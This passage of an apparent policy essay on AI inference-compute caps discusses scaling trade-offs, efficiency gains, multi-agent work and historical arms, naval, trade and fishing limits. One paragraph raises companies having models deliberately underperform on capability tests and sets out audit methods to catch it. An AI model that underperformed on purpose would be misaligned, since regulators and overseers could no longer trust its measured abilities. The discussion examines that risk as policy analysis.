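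Results for coding are similar. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams with four or five workers scored higher than one agent on ProgramBench, a test of building software, but cost more and took longer. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared scores on the same test at each level of spending. An agent that could delegate to copies of itself outscored a lone agent only after spending about four times the lone agent's average cost. When it delegated to a weaker model, its final score was lower than the lone agent's and it still cost more.

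The best evidence for splitting a budget comes from larger groups of agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran 100 agents of an open model with 27 billion weights and divided them into teams of different sizes. An intermediate team size did better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. Separate agents ran out of new ideas quickly, and the first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100.

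Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when the agents worked in teams and 0.64% when they worked separately. Doubling the number of agents therefore raised the score by roughly 13% in teams and 6% separately, which gives an exponent a of about 0.17 and 0.09 respectively. Both are far below the illustrative values above, so if b is even moderately large, a developer working on a single task would soon do better to use extra compute some other way.

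At equal cost, teams of ten such agents overtook OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. But the small model's cost was based on GPU time, and the OpenAI model's on its list price per token. List prices usually include a profit, so equal cost may not have meant equal compute.

### Larger models against more attempts

Another way to enlarge an instance is to use a model with more active weights. One attempt by a model 14 times as large takes about as much computation as 14 attempts of the same length by the smaller model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared the two approaches using the same number of operations. On types of problem where the small model already had some success, extra computation while answering could make it outperform the model 14 times its size. This suggested that smaller models with more computation per answer could be an efficient use of a fixed budget,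 and later work has tried to find the best balance between model size and computation per answer.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula for a model's predicted error. With N weights, D tokens of training data and k attempts at each question, the error is

E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ,

where the other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to data. Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so an inference budget of C buys k = C / 2N attempts. Enlarging the model shrinks the term with N but leaves fewer attempts, which raises the last term. With training data held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a best model size proportional to C^(γ/(α + γ)).

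A developer following this formula would put only part of a larger budget into the size of the model. If α and γ are equal, for example, a budget 100 times as large is best spent on a model ten times as large that makes ten times as many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on mathematics problems in which the best balance between model size and budget followed a power law.

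The benefit of extra computation depends on how it is used. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared asking a model the same question repeatedly with two methods in which the model criticises its own work and tries again. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, repeated asking gave better results with the same number of tokens. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested looping, which puts more computation through a trained model without adding weights. An ordinary model with 14 billion weights was a better use of compute than a looped one with 8 billion, taking only about 1.3 times as long and scoring significantly higher on mathematics problems.

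Splitting compute among parallel attempts can give faster results even when it uses more compute in total. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, gave mathematics problems to a model with 32 billion weights. Reasoning for longer took fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy than writing several answers and taking a majority vote. But the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast, because the answers could be written in parallel. A developer with more work than its budget can cover would choose longer reasoning, because it uses less compute per task. A developer with an urgent problem and spare compute under its cap would run several answers at once.

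### What a thousand agents can do

Some work is too large for one instance to finish in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) adds that dozens of agents took part under a researcher's direction and wrote about 6 billion tokens.

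In a second run, 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent led, and the other 999 took tasks from it and recorded their progress in a shared database. The proof was a seventh as long as the first run's, and the agents used 2 billion output tokens, a third of the first run's 6 billion. A single instance writing 100 tokens per second would need about 230 days to produce that many.

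The second run was much faster and used fewer tokens, but the token saving is little evidence about the effect of team size. The agents ran a newer model, had different tools, and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The budgets also differed, so the two runs can't show whether 1,000 instances do better than 100 larger ones with the same compute. The agents weren't small models either, since each ran an early version of one of the strongest models available.

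Coordination was a problem even on this task, which suits a team unusually well. Martin reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to be worked on.

### Tasks that more instances cannot do

If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

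1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a small model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success. If the chance is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including one. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help. The finding that small models can match larger ones applied to problems the small model already solved sometimes, and these probabilities may explain why.

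On long tasks, p can be very close to zero. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and every one must be right. A small model that gets 99% of steps right completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts. A larger model that gets 99.9% right completes it 37% of the time. If the example lineage runs 10,000 attempts with the small model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 35%, slightly less than for one attempt by the larger model. If the larger model takes 100 times the compute per attempt, the same budget allows 100 attempts, and at least one is nearly certain to succeed.

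Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the right answer. In this example, a checker that wrongly approves 1% of failures would approve about 100 bad attempts and, on average, fewer than one good one. Most of the approved answers from extra attempts would therefore be wrong.

The small model does much better if a checker can test each step separately, because it then needs to redo only the steps it got wrong. It would finish the 1,000 steps in about 1,010 single-step attempts, barely more work than one attempt at the whole task. The work on Fermat's theorem came close to this case, because the software checks each intermediate result and agents can build on any result that passes. A large instance therefore has the greatest advantage on long tasks whose parts are hard to check, such as planning a business strategy or judging whether a research direction is promising.

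Experiments partly fit this pattern. In *GSM-Infinite* (2025), which uses arithmetic word problems of adjustable length, repeated attempts by two small models helped less as problems required more operations. Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the overall score by about the same amount, so equal gains needed exponentially more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven difficult benchmarks and found that larger budgets still improved results considerably in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity. At these budgets, newer models did better mainly because they could solve more kinds of problem and did so more reliably, and they did not consistently use fewer tokens. Giving an older model a larger budget may therefore not make it perform as well as a newer one.

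In the simple model, a task of this kind requires a minimum instance size. If that minimum is 1,000 H100-equivalents, the example lineage can run at most ten instances large enough for the task, and 10,000 small ones could not do it at all, whatever a and b are for other work. A developer who cares about such tasks would use at least part of the budget for large instances, even if small ones were better at everything else.

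### What consolidation does to the aims of a cap

Consolidation most undermines the aim of limiting peak capability, since one instance could grow 10,000-fold without breaking the cap. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Gains from longer reasoning often level off, which would limit how much stronger the enlarged instance became, but Ord expects companies to keep finding ways to raise the level at which gains plateau.

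The giant would need about 55 racks' worth of compute, using the 72-chip racks described earlier. Since a model normally writes one token at a time, much of that compute would have to go into a much larger model, parallel drafts or sub-agents. If regulators counted drafts and sub-agents as separate instances, they would count the giant as several instances. The system would have the same abilities however they counted it, so a limit on peak capability would have to cover the whole system.

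A single strong system is also enough for some kinds of misuse. Ord gives the example of somebody seeking information for making chemical or biological weapons, who needs excellent performance on a few tasks and loses nothing from having fewer copies. A cap that pushes developers towards fewer, larger instances would make this problem worse unless another rule limited the size of each instance.

Consolidation may weaken selection, because a smaller population has fewer variants to select among. The Moran process, used earlier for competition between lineages, can also describe variants competing within one. Among 100 equal instances whose training, memory or instructions can differ, the chances of taking over are the same as before: 9% for a variant that is 10% more likely to be copied, against 1% for a neutral one. With ten instances, the chances are 15% and 10%, so a copying advantage matters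 less relative to luck.

Ten instances would also produce only a tenth as many new variants as 100, if each instance has the same small chance of producing one. When the two effects are multiplied, variants that are better at spreading would take over about a sixth as often in the smaller group.

This benefit depends on how the developer consolidates. If the small instances all ran identical weights with the same instructions, selection had little variety to act on, and merging them removes little. If the developer trains a larger model to replace them, that model is a new variant that immediately controls the entire budget. A harmful trait that arises in one of 10,000 varied instances starts with a ten-thousandth of the lineage's compute, while one that arises in a single large instance starts with all of it.

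## Gaining capability without more inference compute

Developers keep training better models and writing better software for the same chips, so a chip-hour does more work over time. This weakens the case for a compute cap, which assumes that a lineage's inference compute measures its power. A lineage that runs 10,000 H100-equivalents both this year and next may become several times stronger without exceeding its cap.

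Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

X = ν × Z,

where Z is a fixed stock of inference compute and ν is the useful output of each unit. If ν doubles, X doubles without a single new chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts this in terms of hardware: with better algorithms, a fleet of chips is comparable to a larger fleet without them.

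### How the same chips do more

An instance's compute depends on its number of active weights and its speed, and more training changes neither. A developer can train a model of the same size on ten times as much data, and each token will take as much compute as before. In the error formula given earlier, this raises D, the amount of training data, and leaves the other variables unchanged. The gain shrinks as D grows, because the errors that come from the model's size and the number of attempts remain.

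Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for little training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A cap on inference compute would still limit some of this gain, because this kind of training teaches a model to reason for longer, which uses more tokens and therefore more inference compute.

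Distillation reduces the compute needed to run a model by training a small student model to learn from a large teacher and then run in its place. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and its training took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If inference compute is proportional to the number of weights, a cap that allows 10,000 copies of the teacher allows about 16,700 of the student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a trained model in such ways cuts training compute by up to a factor of about ten, and the new model can match or beat the one it learned from. A developer under an inference cap could therefore train a model too large to run widely, use it for a while as a teacher, and deploy only the students.

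Better algorithms work in two ways. Some reduce the arithmetic per token, for example by activating fewer weights. Others, such as FlashAttention, a 2022 method for computing attention, do the same arithmetic but keep the chip waiting less. If a chip spends 70% of its time waiting for data and new software cuts this to 40%, the chip does twice as much work per hour. A cap on chip-hours allows all of this extra work, while a cap on operations performed allows none of it. Under either cap, a developer can still gain by using algorithms that need fewer operations.

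### Inference for users and inference for training data

Ord, writing for the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes between extra inference used at deployment to answer users' requests and extra inference used during training to produce data for the next model. For example, a developer might have a reasoning model write many proofs and computer programs, test them, and add the best to the new model's training data.

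Ord's main example of how far this can go is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. It began as a neural network with random weights that could suggest a move without searching. DeepMind then added a search that called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made the program play much better but use much more inference compute. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself this way, DeepMind trained the network on the results, so that it learned to pick the moves the search had found without doing the search. The improved network then guided a better search, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

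After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network alone reached 3,055, which is professional strength. Training used a great deal of inference compute once, and afterward the network could play at a professional level with almost none.

Ord doubts that the method will transfer easily to language models. The gains might level off quickly, and each round might need a larger model. As of his October 2025 report, no lab was known to have made the method work for language models.

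Whether a compute cap restrains such a cycle depends on which inference it counts. If it counts only inference for customers, the whole cycle falls outside it. If it counts all inference, data production competes with customers for chips, but the competition may be brief. Suppose the example lineage sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days to produce training data, at a cost of 720,000 chip-hours. If the resulting model does the same work with half the compute, the lineage gains the equivalent of 10,000 extra H100s and recovers the cost in three days. (This leaves out the training itself, which an inference cap doesn't count.)

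Ordinary use can also produce training data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, on serving outside customers. It warns that a company could train on the logs of its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm generate data and send it back, and proposes banning both. It is harder to stop a company that knows when the rule will start from producing its data beforehand. A cap on current inference has the same problem.

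In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that wrongly includes harmless work to one that wrongly leaves out work that speeds up AI. A regulator could apply the same preference in doubtful cases, which is a further reason for a lineage cap to count inference done in training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute, which would help outsiders compare the two uses.

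### How fast efficiency improves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To see what compute alone adds, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared the same data and methods. They found that capability rises by about 0.168 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the frontier, capability was also rising by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute explained. The annual gain in efficiency is therefore

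e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate depends heavily on which Llama comparison is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

A compute cap applies to running models, so the more relevant rate is the fall in inference compute for a fixed task. Tadepalli's main source puts this fall at about 3.2-fold a year for a set score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better chips. Because the figure comes from a few open models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates from training to get about 2.5-fold, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. Sixfold is near the top of Tadepalli's range.

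Prices fall much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond was about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and in less than 18 months it fell to 0.04 cents. The drop is steepest at first, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it.

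The cost of a task can therefore fall faster than the compute it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplied by Tadepalli's 3.2, that would make a fixed task about 4.2 times cheaper each year, close to the slower rate that Roodman and Bye find once the early premium has gone. The rest of the 13-fold fall probably comes more from shrinking profit margins than from better use of chips. A cap in dollars would weaken at roughly the full 13-fold rate, whereas a cap in H100-equivalents weakens only as fast as algorithms improve.

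Researchers disagree about how much of AI's recent progress came from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most gains at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while algorithms that all developers share improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to figures that outsiders must estimate, and he writes that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Studies that rely on such estimates would attribute to compute some gains that came from algorithms, which may explain part of the disagreement.

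*Is there "Secret Sauce"* also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Two lineages under the same cap could therefore have very different capabilities.

### What happens to a fixed cap

Suppose the example lineage stays at 10,000 H100-equivalents while its algorithms improve. The table shows how many H100-equivalents it would have needed to do the same work with its original algorithms, and the cap that would hold its effective compute constant.

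| Annual gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After two years | Constant-effect cap after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 25,000 | 62,500 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 3.2-fold | 32,000 | 102,400 | 3,125 | 977 |
| Sixfold | 60,000 | 360,000 | 1,667 | 278 |

If the work done per unit of compute grows sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall by five sixths every year to hold the total work constant. The sixfold row is based on inference improving as fast as Ho and colleagues' figure for training, which may be too fast. Even at 2.5-fold a year, a fixed cap allows more than six times the original work after two years.

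How efficiency gains affect selection depends on why the share of compute matters. If one of two lineages under equal caps becomes 3.2 times as efficient and the other doesn't improve, each still has half of the chips, but the first does 76% of the work. The cap stops it from spending its higher earnings on more inference chips, but not on training better successors.

Effective compute also misses one kind of progress, because it measures output only on tasks the AI can already do. If a lineage learns to do work that no number of its old instances could do, the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of its old output.

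Tadepalli's model of AI progress is directly relevant to a capped lineage that does AI research, because it holds fixed both the inference compute that runs AI researchers and the number of human researchers. In the model, progress can still speed itself up if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough and efficiency at least doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimate is that efficiency rises about 2.1-fold per doubling of effort, which barely meets the second condition. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli says the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of such an acceleration. The model also ignores shortages of compute for training and experiments. Still, a fixed inference cap clearly doesn't guarantee that progress won't accelerate.

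### Capping the research itself

Because better algorithms weaken the cap, a regulator might try to limit the experiments that produce them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how well this would have worked in the past. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original publication.

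Barnett then tested two kinds of limit. An operation cap limits the total number of operations a researcher may use over some period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the speed of the chips a researcher may own or use. An operation cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

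A cap on operations and a cap on hardware would block different research. The experiments behind the transformer, the design today's language models are based on, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight older chips. The example lineage performs that many in four seconds. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed almost no operations but used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a strict operation cap would allow it but a hardware cap of eight H100s would not. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be checked without a long training run. Barnett's list suggests that some activities that use little compute matter a good deal, although Westover and Sheffield treat such activities as unimportant for a compute restriction.

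His figures miss failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and whatever companies keep secret, so the real compute was higher, though researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. On current trends, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, so caps at those levels may slow progress by then. But an inference cap doesn't limit these experiments unless AI instances are running them.

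### Adding a limit on training

One option is to cap training compute as well. This would remove the simplest way to gain capability, which is to train more while using the same inference compute. Each cap would also limit some of the ways around the other. For example, extra inference can make up for less training. Ord describes a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. A lineage at its inference cap could do this for only a few tasks at a time.

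AI progress would slow but continue if training compute stopped growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Tadepalli's figures imply that this length has been growing about sevenfold a year since 2023, and that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the length would still grow about 2.4-fold a year with no growth in training compute.

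A training cap is also hard to set. Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27, though he counts operations more broadly, which may raise the models' totals. Rules that count only the final model's training leave out the compute used for any teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume reusing models cuts training compute by up to tenfold, so a student trained with 10^25 operations could count as 10^26.

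*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to update compute thresholds over time and complement them with other measures, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as algorithms improve. Epoch AI doubts that updating will be enough. It would be enough if pre-training simply became more efficient, but developers keep adding stages beyond pre-training, and nobody knows well how much capability each one adds per operation.

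### Lowering the cap on a schedule

A regulator could instead announce in advance that the cap will fall, say by 14% a month, enough to offset a sixfold annual gain. Companies could plan for this, and auditors would need no new measurements.

The weakness is that nobody knows the right rate, and mistakes compound. If the schedule assumes sixfold gains and the true rate is 2.5-fold, the lineage's effective compute falls to 42% of its original level after one year and 17% after two. If the schedule assumes 2.5-fold gains and the true rate is sixfold, effective compute rises to 5.8 times its original level after two years. The rate may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now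 does some of the research. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a 3.2-fold annual gain would become about tenfold.

A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. After two annual sixfold cuts, the example lineage would be limited to 278 H100-equivalents, about one and a half of the 72-chip racks described earlier. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have added 10% to the original cap, but it is 3.6 times the reduced one. The schedule would also push every developer to do the efficiency research that makes the cuts necessary, since a lineage whose algorithms don't improve would lose five sixths of its work each year.

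### Tying the cap to measured capability

The cap could also depend on the lineage's measured capabilities. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 applied a similar idea to training. As Pistillo and Villalobos recount, it would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, used fixed thresholds for compute and cost instead.

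For an inference cap, the rule could be

C_max(t) = C₀ / e(t),

where C₀ is the original cap and e(t) is the lineage's efficiency relative to the start. If a fixed set of tasks took the lineage 1,000 chip-hours at the start and 400 a year later, e is 2.5 and the cap falls from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 4,000. The developer then gains no extra output from better algorithms, so it has less reason to look for them.

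A company has a reason to make its models look worse than they are if its compute limit depends on their measured capability. AI Futures Project, which suggests adjusting limits on research compute this way, expects that companies might have models deliberately underperform on tests. It thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested skills, which should bring out hidden ability. It also suggests having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it trained models to underperform. Ord adds that testers should allow a model plenty of inference, since a short test can miss what it could do with more time.

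Developers could also agree on an indicator that doesn't depend on test-taking. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One problem for a lineage cap is that a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at mathematics and coding without changing its pretraining loss.

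Measured efficiency is similarly uninformative about new abilities. If the original model could not do a task with any number of chip-hours, e for that task is infinite. A regulator would have to decide by some other means how far to lower the cap when a lineage gains such an ability.

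## When other rules limited number but not size

Governments have capped numbers before, in weapons, trade and fishing. A 1972 arms agreement limited the number of missile launchers, a Canadian scheme that began in 1969 limited the number of salmon boats, and a 1981 trade restraint limited the number of Japanese cars sold in the United States. Under these limits, missiles became more powerful, boats larger and cars better equipped. A 1922 naval treaty did the opposite for cruisers, limiting the size of each ship but not the number.

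### Missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze both countries' long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). It counted launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

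| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

Each side could add tubes, up to its limit, only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The agreement also forbade converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones but did not limit warheads.

The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. A Minuteman III, its newest land-based missile, carried three warheads but counted as one launcher. The United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967, according to the magazine Russian Life (2007), and MIRVs gave it a lead in warheads even though the Soviet Union had about 2,350 launchers to the American 1,710.

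The MIRV programme predated the agreement and was meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so the agreement didn't cause this growth. The freeze did have some value. Russian Life reports that the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, a pace that would have added 1,000 over the agreement's five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as essentially a holding action that gave the two sides time to negotiate something broader.

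The broader rules covered what each launcher carried. The November 1975 draft of the next treaty, SALT II, has one article for the total number of launchers and another for a MIRV limit, as the contents page of the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, went further. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* lists its three main limits for each side:

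- 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 6,000 "accountable" warheads
- 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight, the load that the ballistic missiles can lift

The warhead limit allowed an average of 3.75 warheads per missile or bomber. The treaty also allowed the Soviet Union 154 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, and banned missiles with more. Under the 1972 rules, each of those heavy missiles would have counted the same as a missile with one warhead.

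The throw-weight limit worked like a compute cap, because a country could use it up with many small missiles or fewer large ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty defined a heavy missile as one with a launch weight above 106 tons or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. About 827 missiles of exactly 4,350 kilograms would have used the whole 3,600 tons, so a country that wanted all 1,600 launchers had to make many of its missiles smaller. START I still left a gap for bombers, because it counted a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many it carried.

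### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. For capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, it set a total tonnage for each country and a maximum size for each new ship. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons in the long run, enough for 15 ships of the maximum 35,000 tons. Aircraft carriers had similar limits, with a total of 135,000 tons for each of these two countries and a general maximum of 27,000 tons per ship.

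The Washington Naval Treaty let countries build any number of cruisers, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), the delegates discussed limiting the number or total tonnage of smaller warships but dropped the idea after a heated dispute. They took the 10,000-ton maximum from a class of British cruisers, and it soon became the standard size for new ones. The publisher's summary of *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books) also says that the treaty shifted emphasis to large cruisers.

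Britain suffered from this more than most. Its navy wanted 70 cruisers to police the empire, and the naval history site Weapons and Warfare says Britain could not afford that many at the new standard size. Seventy ships of 10,000 tons would have totaled 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's allowance for capital ships. A navy that built smaller cruisers to save money risked meeting larger ones in battle. Britain therefore argued for a lower size limit at conferences in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930.

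The London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers for Britain, the United States and Japan. It split cruisers into two groups by gun size and capped the total tonnage of each group. It also capped the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches.

| | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Their total tonnage | Total tonnage of other cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
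| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The line at 6.1 inches created a new loophole. Japan built cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, so the ships counted toward the second group, and later replaced each ship's guns with ten 8-inch ones.

Aguirre's proposed inference limit resembles the 1922 rule for cruisers, because it applies to each system and does not limit the number of systems. The naval case suggests that the limit may become the normal size, because a developer may feel it has to build up to the maximum if its rivals are likely to do so.

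### Cars

In May 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would limit car exports to the United States, under pressure from American politicians who wanted to protect the American car industry. The limit was 1.68 million cars a year for the first three years and 1.85 million in the fourth. A small, basic car counted the same as a large, luxurious one.

*A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, 1985), a report for the US International Trade Commission, tracked sales by Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Mazda. From 1980 to 1984, subcompacts, the smallest class, fell from 66.8% of these companies' American sales to 48.4%. Compacts rose from 20.9% to 33.4%, and luxury and sports models from 12.3% to 18.2%. Cheaper petrol also made American buyers more willing to choose larger cars in these years, but McElroy and colleagues attribute the change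 mainly to the export limit.

In *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (1993), the economist Robert Feenstra measured how much the cars improved. He used a statistical model to estimate how much a car's price depends on its weight, width, height, horsepower, transmission type, power steering and air conditioning, and combined these features into an index of quality. He also estimated the quota premium, the extra amount a seller could charge per car because the limit made cars scarce.

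| Year | Quality index | Price index | Quota premium per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1981 | 107.4 | 119.8 | $434 |
| 1982 | 112.8 | 129.1 | $707 |
| 1983 | 117.4 | 131.6 | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 121.3 | 138.8 | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 125.8 | 149.0 | $256 |

Quality rose 7.4% in the first year of the limit, compared with 1.3% the year before. By 1985 it was about 26% higher than in 1980, which accounts for roughly half the rise in price.

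A limit on numbers encourages this because it makes the right to sell each car valuable. Suppose a plain car costs $5,000 to make and gives its owner 100 units of benefit, while a better one costs $6,000 and gives 118. The table shows the cost per unit of benefit with no restriction, with a limit that makes each permit to export a car worth $1,000, and with a 25% tariff.

| | Plain car | Better car |
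|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $50.00 | $50.85 |
| Permit worth $1,000 | $60.00 | $59.32 |
| 25% tariff | $62.50 | $63.56 |

The plain car is the better deal without a restriction. It remains so under the tariff, which raises the cost of both cars by the same proportion. The permit costs the same for either car, so it adds less cost per unit of benefit to the higher-quality car, which becomes the better deal.

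Japanese trucks provide a rough test of this reasoning because the United States taxed them at 25% from August 1980 but did not limit their number. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) found substantial upgrading in the cars and no clear change in the trucks. Of the four cases, the car restraint is therefore the strongest evidence that a count cap itself causes growth.

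In 1985, Japan raised the limit to 2.3 million and the estimated premium fell so far that it could have been zero, yet quality rose by another 3.7%. Either some of the earlier improvement would probably have happened without the limit, or companies that had moved to better models had no reason to go back.

The two governments never added a limit on size. The limit on the number of cars stayed at 2.3 million through the end of the decade, according to *Auto Prices and Exchange Rates* (2007), and it never covered the cars that Japanese companies began building in the United States in 1982.

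An earlier restraint on steel limited weight instead of number. From 1969 to 1974, it capped the tons of steel that Japanese and European producers sent to the United States. Boorstein and Feenstra found that the quality of the imported steel rose by 7.4%, most strongly in the first year. Exporters could not send more tons, so they sent more valuable steel. A compute cap has the same weakness when developers learn to do more with each chip-hour.

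### Salmon boats

By the 1960s, British Columbia had far more salmon boats than it needed to catch the available fish. In December 1968, Canada's fisheries minister, Jack Davis, announced a plan to license the boats and stop their number from growing. According to Swenerton's *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy* (1993), a boat that had caught more than 10,000 pounds of salmon received an "A" licence, and its owner could replace it with a new boat. At first, the rules did not limit the size of the new boat.

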